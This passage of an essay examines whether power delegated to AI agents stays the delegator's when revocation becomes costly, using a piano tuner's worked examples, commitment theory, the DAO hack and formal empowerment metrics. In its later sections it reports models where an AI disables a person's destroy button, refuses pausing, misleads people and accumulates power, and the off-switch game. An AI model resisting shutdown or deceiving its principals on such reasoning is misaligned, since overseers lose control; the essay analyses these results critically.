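All of this evidence comes from single conversations with one company's assistant, so it can't show whether anyone's wish to leave faded over months. Flagged conversations made up a larger share of rated conversations in late 2025 than in late 2024, but the researchers couldn't tell whether this was because of the model or a change in who was using and rating it.

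Not wanting to leave can also be sensible. When METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, began a new experiment on programmers' productivity in August 2025, significantly more of them declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. METR's previous study had found that AI tools slowed experienced developers by 20%. But METR thinks the refusals probably made the new experiment underestimate the benefit of newer tools, so the developers who refused may have been right about how much AI helped them.

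### The cost of leaving alone

Ruth is a piano tuner in a town with five others. Once the others all have agents that answer enquiries within a minute, she will lose about £200 of work a year if she gives up her own agent and goes back to answering enquiries in the evening, because customers book with whoever replies first. If all six gave up their agents, nobody would be faster than anyone else and she would lose very little. So the cost of withdrawing depends on five people she can't control. They could all agree to withdraw together, but each would then gain by quietly keeping an agent.

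Kulveit and colleagues expect this to happen on a much larger scale. They think companies that insist on close human oversight will lose out to those that hand more decisions to AI, and that countries will face the same pressure from their rivals. They also expect some activities to become impossible without AI, much as people already need lawyers to deal with the legal system.

This prediction is based on incentives rather than measurements, and it assumes that handing over control is an advantage. METR's earlier result suggests that it isn't always, since a team of experienced developers in early 2025 might have done better without AI. The pressure to hand over control should grow as the tools improve, and it will be greatest where customers can see the speed or the price but not the oversight.

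### Ruth's ten years

Suppose all the agents on the market share the same faults, so if Ruth withdraws, she has to do her own paperwork again with whatever human help she can find. Faithful service from the agent would be worth £1,000 a year. As before, she leaves if the coming year's service is worth less than her alternative minus the cost of leaving. She can raise at most £400 at once.

| Year | What has changed | Her alternative | Cost of leaving | She leaves if service is worth less than |
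|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | She still answers a few letters herself | £400 | £50 | £350 |
| 3 | She has forgotten how her accounts fit together | £350 | £150 | £200 |
| 5 | The last bookkeeper in town has retired, and only the agent knows why it arranged her policies as it did | £300 | £300 | £0 |
| 7 | The other tuners' agents answer enquiries within a minute | £100 | £500 | −£400 |
| 10 | Her bank and insurer deal only with agents | £0 | £900 | −£900 |

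Leaving gets harder each year because there are more arrangements she would have to work out, and help with them is harder to find. By year five, it is still worth using her right to revoke if the agent does more harm than good, but no longer if the agent is merely useless.

By year seven, her right to leave exists only in name. Leaving would cost £500, which she can't raise, so she would have to stay even if the agent were harming her. Spreading the cost over three more years of work wouldn't help much, because it would still come to £167 a year for an alternative worth £100.

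The table doesn't include the agent's influence, because that influence changes what Ruth thinks the service is worth. If the service in year three were worth £150, she ought to leave. But if the agent's reports made her think it was worth £400, she would stay, and her right to leave would have become useless four years earlier than the table shows.

Ruth never decided to give up her right to withdraw. Each year she saved herself a little trouble and had no obvious reason to stop.

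### What a way out is worth

In 1974, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher worked out how to value a decision that nobody can reverse. Their example was a development that destroys a natural area. If people will know more next year about what the area is worth, building now takes away their chance to use that knowledge. Economists call the value of keeping that chance quasi-option value, and it exists even for someone who doesn't mind risk.

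Suppose that in Ruth's first year there is a 90% chance that the agent will serve her faithfully next year, which is worth £1,000 to her, and a 10% chance that it will do her £1,000 of harm. She will find out which at the start of next year. If she can't withdraw, she can expect 0.9 × £1,000 − 0.1 × £1,000 = £800. If she can, she will go back to her paperwork if she learns that the agent will harm her, and get £350 after the cost of leaving. She can then expect 0.9 × £1,000 + 0.1 × £350 = £935.

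The quasi-option value is the difference, £135. Ruth should be willing to pay up to that much a year to keep her fallback, perhaps by doing her own letters one month in twelve. If the chance of a bad agent were 1%, the value would be £13.50, and she might reasonably let the skill lapse. If she had no way to find out that the agent had turned bad, the value would be zero, because she would never use the fallback. An agent that misreports its work therefore destroys the fallback's value even if the fallback still works.

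She is unlikely to do this sum, because she never faces the whole £135 at once. Skipping one evening's practice saves an evening and makes withdrawal only slightly harder. She also has no reason to count the effects of her choices on other people. When she stops paying the bookkeeper, she saves a fee, but the bookkeeper will retire sooner, which affects everyone else in town.

Maintaining a fallback can also do more harm than good. Zhou cites an analysis of 44 trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of colonoscopies with AI and 36.7% without it. If that difference holds in ordinary practice, which some studies give reason to doubt, doctors who switch off the AI to keep up their skills will miss adenomas they would have found with it. Simulations would avoid this harm, as long as they preserved the skills equally well.

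### When a whole society can't withdraw

Kulveit and colleagues apply similar reasoning to economies, cultures and states. People steer these partly on purpose, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. But governments and companies also look after people because they need them to work, pay taxes and follow orders. If AI does the work, that need shrinks and these deliberate methods weaken too, since a strike, for example, has little effect on an employer who doesn't need the strikers.

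States that live on oil revenue can be less attentive to their citizens, and a government that drew most of its taxes from AI companies might be in the same position. Elections would go on, but politicians might rely on AI systems to tell them which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing laws mean. Soldiers and police officers can refuse an order, and a state that automates their work loses that kind of override.

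On this account, the usual remedies can make things worse. For example, if the state supported people whose work AI had replaced, they would come to depend on it just as it stopped needing them. People as a whole can lose the ability to change direction even if no AI system plots against anyone and each does what its user asked.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that this account includes only feedback loops that make the problem worse. He thinks it leaves out people who notice what is happening, organise and fight back. Their expectations alone can change events, as when customers who fear a bank will fail withdraw their money and cause it to fail. He therefore expects conflict, reversals and perhaps a sudden social break, possibly before the most advanced AI arrives.

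The possibility that people would fight back is a good objection to the idea that societies would slide quietly into dependence, but it is less clear that they would win. Protests work best against governments that need the protesters' cooperation, and Kulveit and colleagues expect that need to decline. They also think AI could help a state predict and stop unrest. If the objection and these predictions are both partly right, resistance has a much better chance early on, when fewer people can see a reason for it.

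Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, think delegation becomes dangerous when people permanently lose the ability to change the goals, the rules and who is in charge. People delegate decisions all the time and keep this ability, but they can lose it even while formal authority stays where it was.

How much influence people have now is a separate question from how likely they are to avoid losing it permanently. People living under a month of emergency rule may have little influence over their government but an excellent chance of getting it back. Citizens who can still overrule any AI decision may have substantial influence now but a high risk of losing it permanently if their country has stopped training anyone who understands those decisions.

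Sienicki and Sienicki add that a failure to recover by some date doesn't prove that recovery is impossible. This is a fair challenge to Kulveit and colleagues, who call the loss "effectively irreversible" but give reasons to expect the loss rather than evidence that nobody could undo it. The challenge also applies to Ruth's case, because although she can't withdraw by herself in year ten, a law that made banks deal with people again and a college that trained bookkeepers could restore her ability to do so.

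### Who ends up with the power

Who gained the power that Ruth lost depends on who can now change what her agent does.

If a provider can alter a customer's agent as it pleases and she can't leave, the provider holds the power she delegated to the agent. Seven years in, it could release an update that moves her savings into funds that pay it commission. She might notice and object, but she would have nothing to threaten the provider with.

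An AI system holds the delegated power if its choices decide what happens and nobody, including the provider, can correct them in time. Summer Yue's agent had this power over her inbox for a few minutes, until she reached the computer it was running on. An agent would keep such power longer if it controlled enough money to rent its own computers and no company could shut it down. Kulveit and colleagues mention that some AI systems might effectively own themselves.

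The power can also go to nobody, when many parties shape the outcome together and none can change it alone without unacceptable losses. Suppose agents now choose people's savings accounts, so banks start to design the accounts for agents, and the accounts become too complicated for any person to follow. Ruth's provider could build an agent that preferred simple accounts, but the agent would get worse rates and the provider would lose customers. If a bank offered simple accounts, few agents would pick them. Everyone involved might prefer the old accounts and still be unable to bring them back.

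Pettit's theory does not easily cover this last case. Domination requires a person or company that could interfere with Ruth at will, and here there may be none. She doesn't depend on anyone's favour, yet she has no more control over her savings than she would under a master. She also has nobody to complain to. A regulator could order a provider to undo its update, and an engineer might find a way to stop a runaway agent, but simple savings accounts would return only if a great many banks and providers changed at the same time.

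## Giving up the right to withdraw on purpose

Ruth lost the ability to withdraw over ten years without deciding to give it up. Other people give it up deliberately, because they can do more without it. If someone can increase her power by making a delegation hard or impossible to undo, it seems wrong to say that the power is hers only while she can undo the delegation.

### Ulysses and the drinks cabinet

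In Homer's *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He has his crew plug their ears with wax and tie him to the mast, and he orders them to tie him tighter if he begs for release. While the song lasts, he can't revoke the order, override it or leave. Yet the safe passage seems to be his own doing, since it happened as he planned.

Simpson (2017) describes an example of Philip Pettit's in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*. A man who wants to drink less gives a friend the key to his alcohol cabinet, and she promises to return it no sooner than 24 hours after he asks. If he asks for it tonight and she refuses, she interferes with his choice, but on terms he set, so in Pettit's view she doesn't dominate him. If she kept the key because he annoyed her, or out of concern for his health, she would dominate him even if he waited the same 24 hours.

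The example shows that a person can stay in control without an immediate override, but not that he can do so without revocation, because the drinker can always end the arrangement after a day's wait. The delay also means the friend doesn't have to judge the drinker's reasons. A craving at ten o'clock has usually passed by the next evening, but if he wants the key because his sister is visiting at the weekend, he will still want it the next day.

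Ulysses could not withdraw his orders during the song, but his crew were to untie him once the ship was out of earshot, and he would then regain command. For a short binding with a known end, control beforehand and afterwards seems to be enough. The strong form of the thesis can allow for this if it is applied to the arrangement as a whole rather than to every minute of it, but it can't allow for a binding that lasts for life.

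### Telling an impulse from a change of mind

A person with bipolar disorder might write an advance directive while well, asking doctors to treat them during a future manic episode even if they refuse at the time. Psychiatrists call this a "Ulysses contract". In a UK survey by Tania Gergel and colleagues (2021), most respondents with the disorder supported such directives, mainly because they thought illness distorted their judgement.

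The woman might refuse lithium because mania has convinced her that nothing can hurt her, or because she has learned that the drug is damaging her kidneys. She bound herself only against the first kind of refusal. A 24-hour delay won't show which kind it is, because a manic episode can last for weeks, so somebody has to assess whether she can decide for herself. If that person is independent of the doctors who want to treat her, and she can rewrite the directive whenever she is well, she keeps a good deal of control. Without those safeguards, her doctors could dismiss any change of mind as a symptom.

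Binding is harder to justify when people bind others rather than themselves. Elster (1994), in *Constitutional Courts and Central Banks*, quotes the historian Jens Arup Seip's remark that in politics people only try to bind others. Elster adds that even founders who sincerely want to bind themselves also bind later generations. He thinks an elite put the ban on states printing paper money into the US Constitution to protect itself against the majority.

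Something similar can happen within one life. If Ruth signed away control of her savings at 35, she would still have to live with that decision at 65, when she might have few of the same wishes.

### Winning by being unable to give way

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling argued that the power to bind oneself is an asset in bargaining. Suppose a second-hand piano is worth £2,000 to Ruth and its owner would accept anything over £1,600, so any price in between would suit them both. If Ruth's agent can't pay more than £1,650, Ruth can't raise that limit until the sale is over, and the owner knows all this, he has to take £1,650 or lose the sale. Schelling noticed that people can use agents this way by giving them visible instructions that are hard to change.

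The tactic is risky. It has no effect if the owner doesn't believe the limit is real. If he has bound himself in the same way to accept no less than £1,950, there will be no sale, even though both of them wanted one.

Schelling also pointed out that a company's "right" to be sued is worth having, because hardly anyone would lend to a company they couldn't hold to its promises. Lenders who insist on irrevocable authority as security have the same concern. If Ruth could cancel any agreement her agent made at any time, free of charge, many people would refuse to deal with the agent, and her delegated capacity would shrink.

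This is a problem for the weak form of the thesis. An override on the price limit would give Ruth more control over her agent but less influence over the piano's owner, who would know she could go higher. A defender could reply that the weak form is about how much of a capacity belongs to her, not how large the capacity is. That seems right, but it means someone who wants to get as much done as possible may reasonably choose to own less of that capacity.

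### Delegates that nobody can overrule

Governments have a similar problem with promises, which Elster explains using inflation. Suppose workers want a 2% rise in real pay. If they trusted the government to keep prices stable, they would ask for 2%. But once they have signed their contracts, the government has a reason to let prices rise by 4%, because lower real wages lead employers to hire more people. The workers expect this and ask for 6%. They end up with the same real pay as if they had trusted the promise and the government had kept it, but the country also has 4% inflation.

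A government can escape the temptation by handing monetary policy to a central bank that doesn't share it. In *The Regulatory State and its Legitimacy Problems*, the political scientist Giandomenico Majone (1998) applies this reasoning to independent regulators in general. He argues that a parliamentary majority can't bind the next one, so people have little reason to rely on its policies. A water company can't dig up its pipes and take them elsewhere, so it won't lay them if it expects a later government to hold prices below its costs. Majone cites economic historians who think this is why nearly thirty American states took over utility regulation from cities between 1907 and 1922.

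Delegators usually look for a delegate who wants what they want. Gilardi (2007), in *Same, But Different*, notes that delegating to gain credibility is an exception. A central banker who was as keen as the government to create jobs before an election would add nothing to its credibility.

Thatcher and Stone Sweet (2002), in *Theory and Practice of Delegation to Non-Majoritarian Institutions*, measure a delegate's discretion as the powers it holds minus the controls its delegators can use to constrain or reverse its actions. They expect a government to hand over more power and keep fewer controls the more it wants to commit itself. They report Majone's view that, at the extreme, the government transfers "political property rights" more or less permanently and the delegate becomes a trustee. The trustee may even govern those who appointed it, as the EU's Court of Justice does when it interprets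 the treaties for the member states.

Majone's language suggests that a delegator can benefit greatly from irrevocable delegation without keeping the power. A government with an independent central bank gets low inflation roughly as the child with a trustee gets a bicycle. Unlike the child, the government chose the trustee and wrote the terms, so it deserves credit for setting up the arrangement. But it can't claim each interest rate decision as its own, and the bank would be less credible if the government could.

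### How permanent a commitment has to be

Independent central banks and courts can also "run amok", as Elster puts it. He thinks central bankers quite often belong to dogmatic schools of economics, and that a rigid banker could cause unemployment while the government looked on. He also suspects that some politicians give power away so they can blame someone else when things go wrong.

Majone himself became more worried during the euro crisis. His later paper *From Regulatory State to a Democratic Default* reports that in 2011 Ireland's budget plans went to Germany before the Irish parliament had seen them. Ireland needed rescue loans and no longer had its own currency, so it was in a poor position to object.

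Commitments of this kind are less permanent than they look. In 1998 Majone could cite a 1935 ruling, *Humphrey's Executor*, that barred US presidents from removing members of independent commissions over policy disagreements. The US Supreme Court abandoned that ruling on 29 June 2026. Sherman (2026), in *Supreme Court says Fed’s Cook can keep her job for now*, reports that presidents may now fire the heads of independent agencies at will, except at the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. Anyone relying on the agencies' independence was also relying on judges to keep protecting it.

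A commitment can work without being permanent, as long as backing out takes longer than the temptation lasts. That might mean a day for a drinker, a few years for a government facing an election, and decades for a company laying water pipes. Elster favours checks on the checks, such as the rule then in Romania's constitution that let two thirds of each chamber of parliament override the constitutional court. Bo shows in *Supermajority voting rules* that a committee with a well-chosen supermajority rule can commit itself to a policy and still respond to some surprises. Delegations like these can still be revoked, but only slowly or with wide agreement.

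### Authority that is loaned, not owned

A boss may want to give authority away for good but be unable to. *Informal Authority in Organizations* (Baker, Gibbons and Murphy, 1999) models a firm in which the boss can always overturn a subordinate's decision, and no contract can stop her. The subordinate's authority is therefore "loaned, not owned", and it lasts only as long as the boss finds it worth keeping her promise not to interfere.

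Suppose Ruth takes on an apprentice and promises that he may restore any old piano he finds. He searches harder because he expects to get his way, so the promise earns her £20 a month more than vetting every piano would, even after counting his bad choices. One day he proposes a piano he would love to restore but that would lose her £300. She could refuse, but he would then stop believing her promise and search less hard, and she would lose the extra £20 a month from then on.

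She keeps her promise as long as

*L* ≤ *g* / *r*,

where *L* is what she would save by breaking it, *g* is what the promise earns her each month, and *r* is the rate at which she discounts the future. If *r* is 5% a month, the future earnings are worth £20 / 0.05 = £400, so she lets him have the piano. If he is likely to leave soon and she discounts at 10%, they are worth only £200, and she breaks her promise to save £300.

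Whether Ruth keeps her word also depends on what she knows. If she can't tell a piano that will lose money from a good one, no particular proposal tempts her to break her word. Baker and colleagues show that what a boss knows affects both whether her subordinates can trust her and how much influence she has over their decisions.

The boss can formally hand over authority only by divesting, which for Ruth would mean setting the apprentice up with his own shop. She could no longer overrule him there, but the business would be his. The model therefore supports the thesis, because the boss has the power for as long as she can take it back, and can transfer it permanently only by divesting. The model also shows how revocability hurts her, since a subordinate who doubts her promise won't work as hard. An AI agent works just as hard either way, so the harm comes mainly from outsiders' doubts, such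 as those of a supplier who won't start work until he is sure she will stand by what her agent agreed.

### Mill on selling oneself

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill considered the extreme case of a person who sells himself into slavery. That person uses his freedom once and gives up all later use of it. Mill thought this defeated the purpose of letting people decide for themselves, and that the principle of freedom could not require that anyone be "free not to be free".

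He objects to irreversible choices that bind every later choice, including those the person can't foresee, as a contract to become a slave does. A woman who donates a kidney can't get it back, but she still makes all her other decisions. Ruth's limit on the price of a piano binds one choice for an afternoon, but a permanent delegation of everything she owns would be uncomfortably close to the slave's contract.

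The argument gives less guidance about intermediate cases, such as joining the army for six years. It also does not rule out giving up freedom in exchange for something a person values more, perhaps safety for his children.

Mill had given a more useful argument in *Principles of Political Economy* (1848). People are usually the best judges of their own interests because they have experience of them. But a person who makes an irrevocable decision about the distant future judges before she has that experience and can't correct the decision afterwards. The argument also applies to partial bindings, and it gets stronger the longer they last and the less anyone knows about what they will be like. The drinker has had many evenings to learn about his cravings, but nobody has yet spent ten years with an AI agent like Ruth's.

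### The DAO

In 2016 thousands of investors entrusted their money to The DAO, an investment fund run by a program that was supposed to be beyond anyone's control. The program ran on Ethereum, a blockchain, which is a ledger that many computers keep jointly. Investors put in about 12 million ether, Ethereum's currency, then worth around $150 million. They could vote on what to fund, but under the fund's terms its code prevailed over any description of it, and no manager could step in and change the code.

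They did have a right of exit, because a function in the program let them split off from the fund with their share. On 17 June an attacker used a mistake in that function to withdraw the same share repeatedly before the program updated his balance, and moved about 3.6 million ether into a fund of his own.

The DAO's rules kept the attacker from spending the ether for about four weeks. Meanwhile, Ethereum's developers wrote a new version of the ledger's software that would move the ether to a place where investors could reclaim it. They couldn't make anyone use it, but most of the network adopted it on 20 July.

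Some users refused because they thought a ledger was no good as a commitment if people could rewrite its results whenever they disliked them enough. They continued using the old version, now called Ethereum Classic, where the attacker kept his ether. The rescue split the network permanently and gave everyone a reason to doubt later claims that a program on Ethereum was unstoppable.

The investors also didn't control the override. Each of them depended on developers, and on the people running thousands of computers, to support it. In November 2017 a bug in a digital wallet made by the company Parity froze about half a million ether, worth roughly as much as the whole DAO had been, and the people running the network did not unfreeze it.

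### Delegating to an imperfectly aligned system

A delegator has to decide how much power to give an AI system without being sure of the system's goals or how well it performs. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) sets out when it is rational to delegate under this uncertainty, taking into account the system's accuracy, its alignment (how closely its goals match the delegator's) and its reach (the problems and options open to it).

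Letting a system decide any problem at all requires a great deal of trust. Even if it shares Ruth's goals, she must trust its estimates completely, so that whenever she learns it expects something to be worth at least £100, she expects the same. If its goals may differ from hers, she must come to agree with its preferences between actions once she learns what it believes and wants.

Delegating one kind of decision takes much less. Suppose Ruth thinks there is a 50% chance of rain, and someone will offer her a ticket that pays £1 if it rains, at a price she doesn't know yet. Her agent knows more but is too timid, putting the chance at 60% when rain is certain and 40% when it is impossible. If the ticket costs 50p, the agent buys it only when it is going to rain. If it costs 20p, the agent always buys it, as Ruth would have done. She does no worse by delegating at any price, even though the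 agent would turn down a 90p ticket that she would buy if she knew what it knew.

Access to better options can also make up for misalignment. In another of the paper's examples, Alice faces one of three gambles and gains 0.67 on average by taking only those she doesn't expect to lose on. Bob has the same goals and beliefs but can also choose from two better gambles, so he gains 1.9 on average. Alice would do better by delegating to him even if he charged her 1.2.

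Herrmann and colleagues don't model revocation, but it is easy to add to this example. Suppose Alice will face ten gambles, and there is some chance that Bob is secretly hostile and will lose her 10 on each. She finds out after the first one. If she can withdraw, she plays the other nine herself.

| Chance that Bob is hostile | Alice plays alone | She delegates and can withdraw | She delegates all ten for good |
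|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6.7 | 16.7 | 7.1 |
| 20% | 6.7 | 14.4 | −4.8 |
| 50% | 6.7 | 7.5 | −40.5 |

If she can withdraw, delegating is worthwhile until the chance that Bob is hostile reaches about 54%, compared with about 10% if she can't.

But dismissing Bob wouldn't undo the first gamble. If Alice could lose 1,000 on it to a hostile Bob, she should delegate only if the chance that he is hostile is below about 1.2%. Herrmann and colleagues likewise note that learning by trial and error is less useful as the stakes rise.

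The gain from commitment that Schelling and Majone describe has to be weighed against the loss from being unable to withdraw. At a 20% chance of hostility, Alice loses 19.2 on average by being unable to withdraw, so she should accept this only if other people would give her more than that in return for the commitment. A government might get that much from a central bank, whose results it can check against the inflation figures. It is harder to think of anyone who would give Ruth enough in return for making her whole arrangement with her agent permanent.

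A permanent delegation also has to cover decisions nobody has thought of yet. Over ten years, Ruth's agent would face problems unlike the ones she had judged it on, and what it can do would change with every update. Delegating every possible problem requires complete trust. Ruth would need less than that, because the agent could still be worth having on average, but far more than she needs to let it buy a piano. For the piano, she has to bind herself only until the sale is over, and she can keep the right to dismiss the agent in the meantime, as long as dismissing it doesn't lift the price limit early.

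## Counting delegated capacity in formal measures of human power

Some researchers want to build AI systems whose goal is to give people more power. To measure how much power Ruth has, they must decide whether to count what her agent can do for her. If they don't count it, an AI built to increase her power has no reason to do her paperwork. If they count it in full, the same AI may try to stop her from getting rid of it, since losing it would count as a loss of her power.

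### Power in bits

In 2005, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed a measure called "empowerment", which describes how much difference a person's actions can make to what happens next. Suppose Ruth can press any of four buttons, and each lights a different lamp. Someone who sees only the lamps can tell which button she pressed. Picking out one button from four takes two yes-or-no questions, so Ruth has two bits of empowerment. If every button lit the same lamp, or the lamps came on at random, she would have none. Formally, empowerment is the channel capacity between a person's actions and the resulting states of the world.

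Heitzig and Potham offered an alternative based on goals in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) and revised it the following year. In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026), they object that Klyubin's measure has no clear meaning in terms of what people can achieve. It also ignores human error, so an AI that maximised it would offer people as many options as possible, even if they couldn't cope with them.

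Their own metric starts from a list of goals a person might have, where each goal is a state of the world, or a set of states, that she might want. The AI doesn't try to find out which goal she actually has. For each goal *g*, it estimates *C*(*g*), the probability that she would attain *g* if she wanted it, with a small discount for delay. The estimate takes into account her likely mistakes, what other people will probably do and what the AI itself will do. Her power is then

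*I* = log₂ Σ *C*(*g*)^ζ,

where ζ is a number greater than 1, and Heitzig and Potham suggest 2. If she can be sure of attaining any one of *k* goals, she has log₂ *k* bits. Raising *C* to a power makes reliable goals count for more. A choice between two certain outcomes is worth one bit, but four goals with a 50% chance each add up to only 4 × 0.25 = 1, which is zero bits.

The agent's help affects the metric through *C*. If Ruth wanted her savings in a particular bank, the agent would move them there, so that goal counts as one she can attain. The metric covers both the goals she has and those she doesn't, which fits Pettit's requirement that a preference be decisive whatever its content. But it doesn't reflect his requirement that she not depend on anyone's favour. The oil-rich ruler's subjects would score very well as long as he was likely to stay generous, much as they would on Carter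 and Kramer's probability-based view of freedom.

An AI can be useful without being told what a person wants, at least in a very simple world. Heitzig and Potham trained a simulated robot to increase the power of a simulated person stuck behind a locked door. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way, although nobody had told it where the person wanted to go.

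### What revocation adds to the score

The following figures are invented for illustration. Alone, Ruth can attain either of two goals, so she has 1 bit of power. With her agent she can attain any of 16, so she has 4 bits. There is a 10% chance that the agent will stop serving her. If it does and she can revoke its authority, she is back to two goals and 1 bit. If she can't revoke it, the outcome will be the same whatever she wants, so she has 0 bits.

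| | Agent serves her (90%) | Agent stops serving her (10%) | Average | Risk-averse score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She can revoke | 4 bits | 1 bit | 3.7 bits | 3.2 bits |
| She can't revoke | 4 bits | 0 bits | 3.6 bits | 2.7 bits |

Revocation barely changes the average, because it matters only in the unlikely case and saves only one bit there. An AI designed using the average would have little reason to keep Ruth's cancel button working.

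Heitzig and Potham don't use the average. They give more weight to bad outcomes when they combine the power of different people, different times and different possible futures. For one person at one moment, with all three of the parameters that control this weighting set to 1, the score is

*L* = −log₂ E[2^(−*I*)],

where E is the average over what might happen. If Ruth can revoke, the average inside the brackets is 0.9 × 1/16 + 0.1 × 1/2, or about 0.106, which gives 3.2 bits. If she can't, it is 0.9 × 1/16 + 0.1 × 1, or about 0.156, which gives 2.7. Revocation is now worth about half a bit instead of a tenth.

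Even so, 2.7 bits is well above the 1 bit Ruth has on her own. By this score, she should accept an agent she can never dismiss unless the chance that it will stop serving her exceeds about 47%. Under the strong form of the thesis, she would be giving up one bit of power she owns to get the use of four bits she doesn't own.

The same weighting protects people who have little power. Suppose two people each have only a choice between two options. With the relevant parameter at 1, no gain in power for one of them can make up for taking away the other's choice. An AI using the metric would therefore tend not to help a richer customer if doing so left Ruth with nothing.

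### Asking twice and making promises

Heitzig and Potham work out how an AI that tried to increase this score would behave in several simple situations. Two of their results concern override. In the first, a person wants the AI to do either A or B, but sometimes gives or confirms the wrong order by mistake. The AI must decide in advance how often to ask for confirmation.

Suppose Ruth makes a mistake one time in ten and each step of delay reduces the value of getting what she wants by 1%. If the agent obeys immediately, her score for each goal is 0.89. Asking once for confirmation raises the score to 0.96, but a second request would lower it slightly by adding delay, so the agent asks once. (In the 2025 version of the paper, the agent asked twice because the formula left out the delay in the round where everything goes right.) As people make more mistakes, the agent at first asks more often,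 but then less often because they also become more likely to reject a correct order by accident.

If the action is irreversible, the AI has a second reason to ask. Ruth can't change her mind once it has acted, so waiting preserves a choice for her. It still obeys eventually, since she couldn't attain the goal if it never acted.

Ruth would want roughly this kind of override before her agent signs a contract. But the model assumes that she is as careful with each request as with the one before. In Anthropic's experiment with Claude Code, testers caught fewer dangerous commands after they had seen many requests. If Ruth confirms without reading, she will make the same mistake on a second request as on the first.

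The other result, about commitments, is that an agent that secretly plans to respond to Ruth is worse for her, on this metric, than one that ignores her. Suppose there are two tasks she might want and two buttons. If the agent commits to doing a different task for each button and tells her which is which, she can choose either task and has 1 bit. If it does the same task whichever button she presses, she has 0 bits. If it plans to respond to the buttons but doesn't tell her how, she has to guess. She then has a 50% chance of getting either task, which comes to −1 bit with ζ at 2.

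More generally, Heitzig and Potham prove that an AI serving one perfectly rational person can do no better than to bind itself at the start to the plan it would have followed anyway. The person can then rely on that plan when she makes her own. A binding promise to stop when told would make Ruth's stop command much more useful. But if the plan included disabling one of her controls, the AI would have just as much reason to bind itself to that.

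### The pause button and the destroy button

In their next model, a person can attain some goals alone and more while the AI is running. She may have a pause button, which she can press again to restart the AI, and a destroy button, which is permanent. While the AI is running, it chooses whether to leave both buttons working, disable only the destroy button, or disable both.

For most values of the parameters, the AI keeps the pause button and disables the destroy button. In the 2025 version's example, the person can attain 100 goals with the AI's help, and at each step she has a 1% chance of pausing it and a 1% chance of destroying it. The AI then disables the destroy button even if she could attain 99 of the goals on her own. If the chance of her destroying it is only 0.1%, it leaves both buttons working as long as she could attain about 92 goals by herself. It disables both if she could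 attain almost nothing alone.

These results follow from counting what the AI does for the person as her power. A pause takes that power away temporarily, whereas destroying the AI takes it away for good. A working destroy button adds a little to her score, since "destroy the AI" is one more thing she could choose to bring about, but the permanent loss usually outweighs this gain.

On the strong form of the thesis, this is backwards. If Ruth owns what her agent does only because she can end its authority, then an agent that disables her destroy button to protect her power has removed what made the power hers. She still has the pause button, and if she could leave the agent paused forever, that would be nearly as good as revoking its authority. But the agent decides whether the pause button works, and the more likely she is to press it, the less likely the agent is to keep it working. In one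 case in the 2026 version, where the AI raises the person's power from 90 to 100 on the model's scale, the AI keeps the pause button working only while the chance that she will press it is below about one in eleven at each step.

The model also assumes that the person is always better off with the AI running. She presses the buttons at fixed rates, whether or not anything has gone wrong. The model contains no bad AI for the destroy button to protect her from, which helps explain why the button seems to do more harm than good.

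Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that their AI might sometimes refuse to be paused or destroyed. They doubt that this is clearly undesirable, because the AI would refuse only when refusing increased total human power as their metric measures it. This defence works best when many people rely on the same AI. If Ruth shared an agent with forty other tuners, it would be reasonable to stop her from destroying it in a bad mood. For an agent that serves only Ruth, the defence assumes that the metric measures her power correctly, and someone who wants the button back would dispute that.

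They give the same defence of two other kinds of behaviour. The AI might mislead people about one another if they would all attain more that way. In one example, two people can each cooperate or not, and each does best by cooperating only if the other doesn't. An AI that convinces each that the other won't cooperate gets both to cooperate, which gives them more combined power than accurate beliefs would. The metric counts the result as their power, although neither knows that the AI has misled them.

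The AI might also end up with more power than the people it serves. Heitzig and Potham imagine a robot opening a series of boxes full of switches that each control part of the world. It gives a person the switches whose labels she can read and keeps the rest, because handing over switches she can't use would delay opening the next box. If most of the labels are readable only by machines, the robot soon controls more of the world than she does, even though her score keeps rising. Heitzig and Potham consider it debatable whether this is a problem if people are gaining power too. It would matter to someone who later wanted to dismiss the robot, because her score doesn't show how much more powerful than her it has become.

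### The off-switch game

In an older model, *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), an AI has a different reason to leave its off switch alone. An AI with a fixed goal usually can't achieve it once it is switched off, so it has a reason to disable the switch. The paper instead models an AI that aims to do what is good for a person but isn't sure what that is.

The AI is considering an action worth *U* to the person, and only she knows *U*. It can act without asking, which is worth E[*U*] on average. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can propose the action and wait. If the person is rational, she lets the AI act when *U* is positive and switches it off when *U* is negative, so waiting is worth E[max(*U*, 0)].

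Whatever *U* turns out to be, max(*U*, 0) is at least as large as *U* and at least as large as 0. The average must therefore be at least as large as either alternative:

E[max(*U*, 0)] ≥ max(E[*U*], 0).

Waiting for the person's decision is strictly better for the AI if the action might be good or bad. The AI leaves its off switch working because that decision gives it information about which is the case.

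*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth 2025) illustrates this with an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. An AI assistant is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. It thinks the booking is equally likely to be worth any value from −40 to 60 to her. Booking without asking is worth 10 on average. If it asks, there is a 60% chance that she will accept, and the booking is then worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 18. If the range were −10 to 90, booking would be worth 40 and asking 40.5, so the assistant would still ask, but it would gain only 0.5 by asking instead of 8.

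This model avoids the main fault in the two-button model, because the person presses the off switch for a reason. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also consider an AI that treats her as an ordinary part of its surroundings, who presses the switch at a fixed rate whatever the action is worth. For that AI, waiting never beats the better of the other two options. Heitzig and Potham's AI is in this position because it forms no beliefs about what people want, so it can't take Ruth's wish to destroy it as a sign that it has been harming her.

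They suggest a middle course, in which the AI starts with no view about people's goals and gradually learns which are more likely. Such an AI might learn something from seeing someone reach for the destroy button. But as it learns what Ruth wants, it also becomes less uncertain, and uncertainty is the off-switch AI's reason to wait.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show how this works when the person sometimes makes mistakes. If the AI's beliefs about *U* follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², its incentive to wait is

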